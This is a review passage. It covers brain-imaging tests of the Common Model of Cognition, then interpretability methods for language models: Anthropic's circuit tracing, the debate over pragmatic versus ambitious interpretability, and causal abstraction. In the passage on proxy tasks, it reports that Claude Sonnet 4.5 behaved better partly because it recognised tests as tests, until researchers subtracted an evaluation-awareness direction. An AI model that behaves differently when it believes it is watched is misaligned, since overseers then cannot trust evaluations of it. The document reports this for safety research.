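In *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data*, Stocco, Sibert and colleagues (2021) then ran a larger test with 200 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain scans of healthy young adults. The tasks included recognising angry and fearful faces, gambling, answering questions about stories or arithmetic, and remembering pictures. The Common Model clearly beat six rival models in every task. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom, who had proposed the model, were co-authors of the paper.

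All six rivals have the same five regions but different links between them. The researchers based them on ideas from neuroscience. Three are *hub-and-spoke* models, in which one region exchanges signals with all the others, and the others have no direct links to each other. The hub is the prefrontal cortex, the temporal lobe or the basal ganglia. Anderson had proposed the basal ganglia model, which resembles ACT-R, where information passes between modules through the production rules. Taken at face value, the result therefore counts against a central feature of ACT-R, one of the architectures behind the Common Model.

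The other three are *hierarchical* models, in which signals travel in one direction from perception, through the three kinds of memory, to action. The researchers assumed that long-term memory comes before working memory, so only the position of procedural memory varies, which gives three possible orders.

These rivals are reasonable, but many others are possible. Each of the 20 possible links can be present or absent, so five components allow 2^20, or 1,048,576, networks. Twenty of these differ from the Common Model by a single link, and the test included only one of them, the prefrontal hub. A sixth component would raise the total to more than a billion. *Opportunities and Challenges in Applying Generative Methods* (2024) warns that an expanded Common Model will need different methods, and that researchers will still need a way to compare the alternatives.

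The Common Model also comes in several versions. In the version that won the 2018 test, the basal ganglia control how strongly other regions affect working memory. The version in which they act on working memory directly lost in all four tasks. *The Role of The Basal Ganglia in the Human Cognitive Architecture* (Sibert, Hake and colleagues, 2021) compared similar versions on the 200 people from the larger study. This time the direct version generally did better, except in a task about social behaviour, and a version with both kinds of influence beat the other two in every task. So a test that favours the Common Model doesn't settle what the basal ganglia do.

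### Relative and absolute fit

All these comparisons measure *relative fit*, which is how much better a model does than its rivals, rather than *absolute fit*, which is how well it predicts the data. With enough data, a model can beat its rivals overwhelmingly even if its predictions are poor.

In the 2022 study of the resting brain, researchers analysed 28 minutes of scans from each of 168 people lying still without a task. They chose the regions in a new way, from a database of published brain-imaging results, and the Common Model again came first. Its Bayes factor against every rival exceeded 10^250, and a factor of 150 already counts as very strong evidence.

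The Bayes factors for individual people multiply, so odds of 31 to 1 for each of the 168 people would produce a combined factor of 10^250. Each person contributed about 11,700 measurements, counting all five regions. If the measurements were independent and we ignored the penalty for complexity, a model could reach those odds with squared errors only 0.06 per cent smaller than its rival's. It could have that advantage whether its predictions were excellent or terrible. Sibert and colleagues claimed only that the Common Model was "the best model of those that we have tested so far".

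### Letting the data choose the links

A different method doesn't require a list of rivals. Hake, Sibert and Stocco (2021), in *Inferring a Cognitive Architecture from Multi-Task Neuroimaging Data*, applied *Granger causality* to the scans of the same 200 people. The method, which comes from economics, compares two ways of predicting a signal y:

y(t) = b₀ + b₁ × y(t − 1)

y(t) = b₀ + b₁ × y(t − 1) + b₂ × x(t − 1)

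Granger causality compares two models that predict a signal, y. The first uses only y's own past, and the second adds the past of another signal, x. If the second predicts y significantly better, x is said to Granger-cause y. For example, if past signals from the motor and visual cortex together predict the motor cortex's signal better than its own past alone, researchers infer a link from perception to action.

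Hake and colleagues tested every possible link in each person and task, then combined the results into one network. This network matched the Common Model on 22 of 25 possible connections. Two of the three disagreements were extra links into long-term memory, one from perception and one from action. The researchers suggested that these links could help people remember what they saw and did, so they can use it to guide later behaviour.

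Agreement on 22 of 25 connections is less impressive than it sounds. Five of these represent a region's influence on its own later activity, and the total also counts agreement that a link is absent. A network with only those five connections would already match the Common Model on 16. The prefrontal hub is also a close competitor. If it differs from the Common Model only in lacking the link from perception to action, it must have matched the inferred network on 21, since Hake and colleagues found that the Common Model matched best.

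The two methods also use the same data and brain regions. If the researchers had extracted the long-term memory signal from the wrong region, both analyses would have used that signal. Agreement between the methods therefore helps to rule out an artifact of one statistical method, but not a mistake in matching the model's components to brain regions.

Granger causality can also give links the wrong direction in brain scans, because the delay between neural activity and the BOLD signal varies between regions. If region A drives region B, but A's signal peaks after six seconds and B's after four, B's signal will come first and the analysis may show B driving A. Dynamic causal modelling estimates the delay separately for each region, which is why Stocco and colleagues had preferred it in 2018. Hake and colleagues cited evidence that the two methods perform comparably, but cautioned that their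 revised network might not beat the Common Model under dynamic causal modelling. They also found considerable differences between the networks for individual tasks, so it is debatable whether a single network describes them all.

### Checking each region

None of this showed how well the winning model predicted the signal in each region. Researchers don't usually check this, because they normally choose regions that respond strongly to the experiment. But the Common Model's regions come from theory, so some may hardly respond.

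Steffen and Sibert (2025), in *Less Than the Sum of its Parts*, therefore examined 100 people from the Human Connectome Project who had watched moving shapes that either seemed to interact socially or moved at random. The Common Model again beat the six rivals. Steffen and Sibert then compared its predictions with a flat line at the region's average signal, which had a typical error of about .791.

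| Region's component | Average error of the Common Model | People in whom it significantly beat the flat line (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | .65 | 94 |
| Working memory | .737 | 54 |
| Action | .75 | 45 |
| Long-term memory | .779 | 5 |
| Procedural memory | .786 | 9 |

The predictions for perception reduced the error by about 18 per cent, but those for procedural memory reduced it by less than 1 per cent. If the significance threshold was the usual 5 per cent, chance alone would produce about five successes in 100 people, which is as many as long-term memory had. The test was also easy, because the model's link strengths had been fitted to the same signals. All five regions passed in only two people, and at most three passed in 92 people.

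The seven architectures did about equally well on this test, with the average number of people per region in whom a model beat the flat line ranging from 39.4 to 42.4. The Common Model scored 41.4, slightly below one of the hierarchical models and the temporal hub. So it did not win by explaining activity in more of the brain. This doesn't contradict its win, since small improvements in timing can raise a model's likelihood without changing how many regions pass.

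### What the winning network may reflect

Four of the Common Model's nine links connect working memory with long-term or procedural memory. If the regions for long-term and procedural memory contain almost no usable signal, the scans provide little evidence about those four links. The evidence for the Common Model may then come mostly from the regions for perception, action and working memory, which the other five links connect.

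That could also have given it an advantage over its rivals. The prefrontal hub has four links among the same three regions, but the other two hubs have none, and the hierarchical models have one at most. In those models, signals between the three regions mostly have to pass through long-term or procedural memory, so the models must predict activity there as well. If the scanner can't detect that activity, those models may lose the comparison even if the brain works that way. Steffen and Sibert raised a related concern that the method may effectively ignore the regions it can't fit and select the best network for the rest.

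Steffen and Sibert did not think their results invalidated the earlier studies. The basal ganglia are hard to scan because they are small and deep in the brain, their position varies between people, and blood vessels can distort the signal. Poor predictions for the basal ganglia therefore don't show that they are irrelevant. Also, if a region is equally active in both conditions of an experiment, the method has no difference to explain. People might use procedural memory just as much to watch shapes moving at random as to watch them interact. And if a badly measured region lies between two well-measured ones, the delay between those two could still help identify the right network. Steffen and Sibert also checked only one task, and the memory regions might respond more strongly in others.

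Removing the two regions from the model would not solve the problem, because if the brain does use them, the method could misjudge the timing of the remaining steps. Steffen and Sibert instead proposed adding slow background waves to the model's inputs, as researchers do for the resting brain, so that the model could use changes in activity that don't depend on the experimental condition. They also suggested testing the method on simulated data from a known network.

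Another of their proposals is to test whether the Common Model won because of its particular links or because it had more of them. The method penalises complexity, but nobody has established that the penalty works properly when some regions fit badly. Researchers could generate random networks with as many links as the Common Model and run the same comparison on them. If the random networks beat the six rivals by a similar margin, the Common Model's win would not be evidence for its particular arrangement of links.

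## Circuit tracing: a replacement model for a language model

Stocco's group had to infer what five brain regions were doing from a slow blood signal, and two of the regions barely registered in it. Researchers who study artificial neural networks can instead record every weight and every activation, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). Weights are the numbers fixed by training, and activations are the values the network computes with them for a particular input. Interpretability researcher Chris Olah listed the advantages of studying artificial networks over studying brains in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the first being that one can get the responses of all neurons to any number of stimuli.

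Experiments on networks are also easier to repeat. Solving 8 + 4 changes a person's memory, so their second attempt is never quite the same as the first. But a researcher can run a network with fixed weights on the same problem twice, change one internal value on the second run, and attribute any difference in the output to that change.

Simon and colleagues say the main obstacle is complexity. ACT-R's developers started from a short list of named modules, but interpretability researchers still have to find the network's parts.

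Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method for doing this, called *circuit tracing*, in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method and evaluates it mainly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Building the replacement

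A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers that successive layers read and add to. Most layers have two parts. *Attention* moves information from one token to another, and a *multi-layer perceptron*, or MLP, processes the information at a single token with a large set of neurons. Because single neurons are hard to interpret, circuit tracing replaces them:

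1. Train a second network, the *cross-layer transcoder*, to predict the output of every MLP from the same inputs. Its units serve as features, and training penalises the transcoder both for prediction errors and for using many features at once. A feature in one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is the *replacement model*.
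3. Choose one prompt and correct the replacement model so that it matches the original exactly on that prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output. A feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a later feature contributes 2 to that feature's input.
5. Draw the contributions as a graph, remove the weak ones, and group features with similar roles by hand.
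6. Change the same features in the original network and check whether the effects agree with the graph.

The basic idea came from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, in which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used a separate transcoder for each layer. Anthropic's largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, but on average only 88 were active at any one token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active.

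### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph contained several parallel paths. One handled the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for that pair, which supported sums ending in 5. Other paths handled the approximate size of the numbers, with different degrees of precision, and supported a sum of around 92. Late features combined the two results. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which was Haiku's answer.

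The network's method differs from that of the ACT-R model of 8 + 4, which recalls the answer, and that of the Soar model, which counts. The network needs an intermediate step, which the features for pairs of digits provide, because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. A feature's input is the sum of what it receives from the first number and what it receives from the second, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If a feature is active for both of the first two problems, it must also be active for at least one of the other two, though neither of those has the answer 5. Critics of ACT-R wanted constraints of this kind, which hold whatever knowledge the system has acquired.

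To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features. The last-digit path weakened, the size paths stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. It looks as if the network had added 9 to 9 instead of 6 to 9. If so, reversing the "ends in 9" features should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. But Haiku answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits.

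They also mislabelled some features. Based on samples of ordinary text, they had mistaken the feature for the pair 6 and 9 for a feature for sums ending in 5. They found the error because they could test each feature on all 10,000 problems from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. Nobody can list every possible harmful request, so a wrong label on a "harmful request" feature would be much harder to find.

### Why the exact match is no evidence

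Before any correction, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts the original got wrong and easy prompts, where it was at least 80 per cent confident. Even so, a replacement that disagrees half the time is an unreliable guide to any particular answer. Small errors in one layer change the input to the next, so errors build up across layers.

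The correction in step 3 removes the disagreement by adding an *error term* at each layer and token. If an MLP's output is 10 and the transcoder predicts 7, the error term is 3, which brings the total to 10. The researchers call the corrected version the local replacement. It also copies some scaling factors from the original model, along with its attention pattern, which determines how much information each token receives from every other token. Every activation and the final output then match the original's exactly.

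A transcoder that always predicted 0 would match just as well, with an error term of 10, so the exact match is no evidence that the features describe what the network does. Roberts and Pashler's complaint applies here in an extreme form, because the error terms would fit any output.

The two versions can give different outputs once something changes. If a different input raises the real MLP's output from 10 to 14 but the transcoder's prediction only from 7 to 8, the local replacement gives 8 + 3 = 11 rather than 14. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve by a simpler function that agrees with it at one point. Testing whether the mechanisms are the same requires changing something and checking whether both versions respond the same way.

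### How much the error terms carry

Error terms also appear in the graph, as nodes that influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own. Two scores measure how much of the explanation depends on them. *Completeness* is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or the words of the prompt and not from error terms. The *replacement score* is stricter. It is the share of the influence on the output that the graph can trace all the way back to the words of the prompt. The table gives both scores for a representative prompt and the average number of steps from prompt to output:

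| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

As a rough calculation, if each step in the cross-layer version keeps 80 per cent of the influence, a path of 2.3 steps keeps 0.80^2.3 = 60 per cent. With one transcoder per layer, if each step keeps 78 per cent, a path of 3.7 steps keeps 0.78^3.7 = 40 per cent. Both results are close to the replacement scores. The two versions keep almost the same share per step, so the cross-layer version seems to do better mainly because its paths are shorter.

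Shorter paths may be less accurate, though. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features activating one another. The cross-layer graph reduced them all to features in the first layer. This makes it easier to read, but if the original network passes the information from layer to layer, the graph misrepresents that process, so a higher score can come with a less faithful explanation.

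Readers usually see even less than these scores suggest. Pruning one graph to the default 55 nodes lowered its completeness to 0.70, while a 236-node version scored 0.87.

### What the interventions test

Ameisen and colleagues describe the results of their interventions as generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. In a more systematic test on 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72.

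Some of this agreement was bound to occur. Suppose feature A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a word more likely. When the researchers suppress A, they hold part of the network fixed, so the direct effect on B follows almost automatically from how they calculated the graph. Only the effects on C and the word are real tests. They also usually changed whole groups of features at once, and reported results for the layer where the effect was largest.

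A broader comparison applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, their responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs are more trustworthy about effects over the next few layers than about effects that pass through many layers.

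Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the model's actual output the most important evidence. Their clearest example is a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than a wrong answer after suppressing the Texas features, because damaging almost any important part of the network could cause an error, while few explanations predict "Sacramento".

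Lindsey and colleagues say these published examples are a biased sample of successes. They informally estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Someone who wanted to rely on the method for a new prompt would need to know in advance whether the prompt was in that quarter.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Many of the failures involve attention. Because the local replacement copies the attention pattern, a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that attention selected that word because it followed "Aunt" the last time, a mechanism that earlier research on small models had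 already explained.

The same problem occurs with multiple-choice questions. Haiku is asked when the Second World War ended and picks option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to features that are active on the tokens after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the network computed that 1945 was correct.

Attention depends on pairs of features, one at each of two tokens, so explaining it takes many more numbers. With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 pairs for every two tokens, and a layer typically has several attention heads that each weigh these pairs differently.

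### From single prompts to the whole network

A graph for one prompt is similar to a task model, and a collection of graphs could face the task integration problem. Circuit tracing has an initial advantage because every graph for a given network uses the same transcoder with the same weights, whereas ACT-R modellers often changed the architecture from paper to paper. But the error terms and attention patterns differ for every prompt, and researchers choose the feature groups again for each one. Ameisen and colleagues' ultimate aim is "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid", but they say their own graphs are valid only locally.

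The obvious next step is to ignore individual prompts and read the weights between features directly. Most of these weights turn out to be hard to interpret. With millions of features sharing the same channel, two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together, in which case the weight has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjusted each weight V from a feature i to a later feature j:

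adjusted weight = V × average(aᵢ × aⱼ) ÷ average(aⱼ)

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the two activations, averaged over a large body of text. If the features are never active together, the result is 0. The formula removed many meaningless connections, but it can also remove important ones. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for "can't answer". If the suppression always worked, the two would never be active together, and the formula would assign 0 to a connection that affects whether Haiku answers.

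The approach worked better for arithmetic. When the researchers kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition problems, most of the connections made sense, and they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. So single-prompt graphs can together explain one narrow ability.

Ordinary language is harder to generalise about because the features are often too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Larger transcoders reduced the error but made the features even more specific, which makes it harder to see what different prompts have in common.

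### The method in 2026

In 2025, Anthropic released code for producing the graphs, and other groups have since extended the method. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for training cross-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that handles images and text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to an image generator.

Some of this work makes the claims easier to test. Lindsey and colleagues reported that Haiku plans its rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the next line began, and suppressing "rabbit" made the line end in "habit". They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoder graphs to study planning in models of different sizes. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe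 Prompting* (2025), Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen set two falsifiable conditions for planning in their 2026 study of rhyming. The network must represent the later word before producing it, and that representation must affect the network's output.

Other researchers are trying to reduce the manual work, though human experts still worked out the final circuit in the vision-language study. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* groups a graph's nodes automatically. *ADAG* (2026) describes graphs automatically and builds them from the network's own neurons instead of transcoder features. Its attribution rule ensures that the contributions from a layer add up exactly to the replacement model's output. As with the error terms, this follows from the calculation and doesn't show that the explanation is right.

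Attention remains a weak point. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains a network to use fewer attention connections, which should leave less to explain, but it still freezes attention when computing its graphs. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026) also freezes attention for its graphs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, describes essentially the 2025 method, with frozen attention and error corrections at each layer. Another review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), notes that a replacement model makes contributions easier to trace, but that its usefulness also depends on how closely it approximates the original.

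### Complete understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to explain the whole network. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the transcoder paper, explained the decision in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

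One of the team's reasons was that methods like transcoders leave a substantial error that shows no sign of going away. Also, when a researcher switches off one part of a network, other parts may compensate and hide what that part did. The team had spent much of 2024 reducing the error of sparse autoencoders, a related way of finding features, without learning much about what they were good for. The fit had improved, but nobody knew how good it had to be in absolute terms.

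The team now judges its work by *proxy tasks*, practical tests with a measurable result. Its main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had dropped to 0 per cent, partly because the tests were recognisable as tests. Without a complete explanation of the network, Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in its activations associated with being tested. Subtracting that direction raised the rate to about 8 per cent. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

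Success on a practical test can also mislead, because subtracting a direction might cause bad behaviour as a side effect even if the model still treats the situation as a test. The DeepMind team calls ruling this out a core difficulty, and doing so requires some understanding of the mechanism.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the more ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compared mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect a running program instead of guessing from a few printed messages. Developers who know why a safety method works are also more likely to notice when it will stop working on a future model. As evidence of progress, Gao cited circuits in models that OpenAI had trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. These circuits explain a behaviour with about half a dozen neurons and attention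 channels, whereas a well-known 2022 circuit for a behaviour of similar complexity used more than 1,500 channels. Gao conceded that the comparison is imperfect because the new models were designed to be interpretable.

Gao also acknowledged that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation, and said that circuit tracing gives up some rigour so that it works on large models. Gao thinks this shows how much room there is for progress. A commenter on the post replied that full understanding is probably unattainable. The commenter argued that to be certain of any answer about a network, one would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in it changes that answer, which requires knowing all of its detail.

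For safety, the choice depends partly on what someone wants to establish. An incomplete tool can find a hidden goal, and a practical test can confirm it, but showing that a network has no hidden goal is much harder. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only modest evidence of safety, because their method could easily have missed a problem. Only a far more complete account could justify stronger reassurance, which is the best argument for continuing to pursue one.

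The two camps are closer in practice than their titles suggest. The DeepMind team considers ambitious reverse-engineering a reasonable bet for some researchers, and recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who already has the transcoders. It also accepts predictions about interventions as proxy tasks, so the Dallas experiment would qualify. But in 2026 much of the field has emphasised practical use. A report on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, argues that existing tools are imperfect but good enough to answer many important questions. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 papers, treating their methods as ways to find the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour and then change it.

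## When many explanations fit one network

In circuit tracing, researchers start with a network and work out what its parts do. They can also propose an algorithm first and look for the parts of the network that carry it out. ACT-R's developers did something similar when they assigned modules to brain regions. Both cases raise the question of how freely the researchers could choose the mapping.

### Swapping states between two inputs

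Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. (The journal version followed in 2025.) The mapping gives each variable in the algorithm its own group of neurons and a rule for translating their activations into the variable's value. It may leave some neurons out. Let τ be the translation of states and ω the matching translation of interventions. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers:

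τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

So it makes no difference whether someone intervenes on the network and translates the result, or translates the intervention and runs the algorithm.

The usual test is an *interchange intervention*. A researcher runs the network on one input, the *source*, and copies part of its internal state into a run on another input, the *base*. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compares the two outputs.

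Suppose a small network adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hidden neuron holds x + y, another holds z, and the output is their sum. Two algorithms could explain it:

- Left-first: add x and y, then add z.
- Right-first: add y and z, then add x.

Both always give the correct sum, so ordinary inputs can't tell them apart. Now let the base be 1, 2, 3 and the source 4, 5, 7. On the source, the x + y neuron holds 9. Copying this 9 into the base run makes the network output 9 + 3 = 12. The left-first algorithm also gives 12 when its x + y changes from 3 to 9. If a researcher maps the right-first algorithm's y + z to the same neuron, its value changes from 5 to 12, and the algorithm gives 1 + 12 = 13:

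| | Output on the base | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 6 | 12 |
| Left-first | 6 | 12 |
| Right-first | 6 | 13 |

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. With random digits from 0 to 9, the left-first algorithm scores 100 per cent. The right-first algorithm scores 6.7 per cent if its y + z is mapped to the x + y neuron, and 10 per cent if it is mapped to the z neuron or to both. The right-first algorithm's matches are coincidences. If the source had been 4, 5, 6, for example, both algorithms would have predicted 12, so a test needs many pairs of inputs.

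In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many neurons. A method called *distributed alignment search* handles this by transforming a layer's activations into new coordinates, swapping some of those coordinates, and transforming the result back. A program adjusts the transformation so that the network's outputs after the swaps agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. The original method allowed only rotations, but even a rotation of 16 neurons has 120 adjustable numbers. High agreement is therefore partly a result of the adjustment, so researchers measure it on pairs of inputs they did not use to adjust the transformation.

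### Why a free mapping fits every algorithm

Philosophers met this problem long before neural networks were common. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, trace it to an early proposal that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping matches the system's states to the computation's. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers replied that the causal relations among the system's parts must also match those in the computation. Interchange interventions test for this causal match, but researchers still have to decide which mappings to allow.

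Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the causal requirement is not enough. Suppose the mapping may transform each layer in any way at all, as long as the transformation is reversible. Then every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
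3. In every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable its own neuron and leave one spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second condition means that every layer retains all the information in the input. The mapping can therefore calculate any variable of any algorithm from the layer's state and put it in its own coordinate. After a swap, the mapping must turn the coordinates back into a state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, and the third condition guarantees that such a state exists. Sutter and colleagues consider the conditions reasonable but acknowledge that the second and third can fail.

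The adding network fails the second condition. The inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 produce the same state, although y + z is 5 in one case and 4 in the other, so no mapping can recover y + z. But suppose the network has a third neuron that holds x and has no connection to the output. A researcher can calculate y + z by adding the first two neurons and subtracting the third, which gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 for the base and 9 + 7 − 4 = 12 for the source. To replace the 5 with 12 while keeping x and z the same, the mapping sets the x + y neuron to 10. The network then outputs 10 + 3 = 13, which matches the output of the right-first algorithm.

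The right-first algorithm now scores 100 per cent on every possible swap, even though the network still adds x and y first and never uses the neuron that made the new mapping possible. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't show where a network represents each variable. Here the mapping finds y + z only by combining all three neurons.

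### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a program could find such mappings in practice. In one task, a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons saw two pairs of items and had to output whether the items matched in both pairs or in neither, as opposed to in just one. With rotations, the algorithm that compares each pair separately scored much worse in the third layer than in the first two, which seemed to show where the network kept the comparisons. With a flexible non-linear mapping, the score was close to perfect in every layer, so this apparent evidence about location disappeared.

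The researchers then tried untrained networks with random weights. The most complex mapping still scored over 80 per cent, compared with about 50 for guessing.

The same problem appeared in Pythia, a family of language models, in versions with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete a text that introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to someone. The correct continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to choose the answer. With non-linear mappings, it scored 100 per cent on untrained models of all four sizes, although only the two largest can do the task even after training.

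The theorem doesn't cover these results, because an untrained network fails the fifth condition. They are possible because the score counts only runs with a swap, where the mapping can rewrite the network's state. The mapping can learn to solve the task itself and then put the network in whatever state produces the right answer.

In another experiment, the researchers knew which algorithm was correct because they had trained it into the network. The task was to decide whether "(a = b and c = d) or (c = d and e = f)" was true. One algorithm works out each bracket separately, while the other works out whether c = d and whether at least one of the other two pairs is equal. With rotations, the trained-in algorithm scored about 100 per cent in the layer where the researchers had put it, and the other scored about 75 or 65 per cent, depending on which they had trained in. With non-linear mappings,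 both scored almost perfectly.

But the program didn't always find a perfect mapping. For the task with four items, the researchers also proposed an algorithm that copies the first item and does the rest in one later step. It scored only about 50 per cent, even with a non-linear mapping. The mapping could fit over 99 per cent of 1,000 training examples, but no more than 55 per cent of 1.28 million. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that it can be expressed within a limited size or that a program can learn it.

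### How far the comparison with ACT-R goes

A perfect match is weak evidence here for the same reason that a successful model is weak evidence for ACT-R, which Schultheis proved to be universal. But an ACT-R modeller chooses the rules that run on a fixed architecture, while here the researcher chooses only the translation between a fixed network and a fixed algorithm. Anderson's 1978 argument about mental pictures and lists is a closer parallel because it also depends on translating states back and forth.

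Sutter's theorem about mappings is worse in one respect than ACT-R's universality, which concerns only the answers a model gives. The theorem also covers the effects of interventions, which researchers had hoped would be much stronger evidence.

But the mapping's flaw may also be easier to detect. An ACT-R program for a universal computer works on every input, including new ones, while the mapping in the theorem may be extremely overfitted and so fail on new inputs. Newell thought a theory of the mind had to be universal, but a mapping doesn't need to be able to match every algorithm. Still, a strict limit on mappings could exclude the correct explanation too.

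### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Even when explanations only map individual neurons to simple variables, many can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and test them. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, a logic function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried two common ways of explaining this network.

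One approach was to find a circuit first, a part of the network that computes XOR correctly on its own, and then assign a logic function to each of its neurons. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. The other approach was to choose an algorithm first and then look for neurons that scored 100 per cent on interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms but found perfect mappings for both, 159 in all.

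A single neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only the second is 1, 0.6 when only the first is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If activations above 0.2 count as 1, the neuron computes OR. With a threshold of 0.5 it copies the first input, and with 0.8 it computes AND. Six neurons with three interpretations each would give 729 combinations, though some would be inconsistent with the neurons in the next layer. Part of the ambiguity therefore comes from describing a graded activation as either 0 or 1.

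Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method, and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first method, as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping.

Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations that fit, at least up to four functions. Language models learn many tasks, so the same effect might reduce the number for them too. However, Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that language models may differ from such toy networks, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale should show why.

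### Which mappings should count?

The most direct remedy is to limit the mapping, usually to linear transformations. This makes sense because each neuron receives a weighted sum of the activations before it, so the next layer can read a linearly encoded variable in one step. The network is much less likely to use a variable that only a ten-layer non-linear mapping can extract.

The Pythia results also support limiting the complexity of the mapping. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the name task at around step 3,000 in training. The score with rotations roughly followed the model's own performance, while the score with an eight-layer non-linear mapping was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to see this as support for linear encoding, but could not justify the intuition formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy,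 so they too may have partly learned the task.

Considering only linear encodings can also lead researchers to reject a correct explanation. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A method that assumes linear encoding can't by itself show that the encoding is linear.

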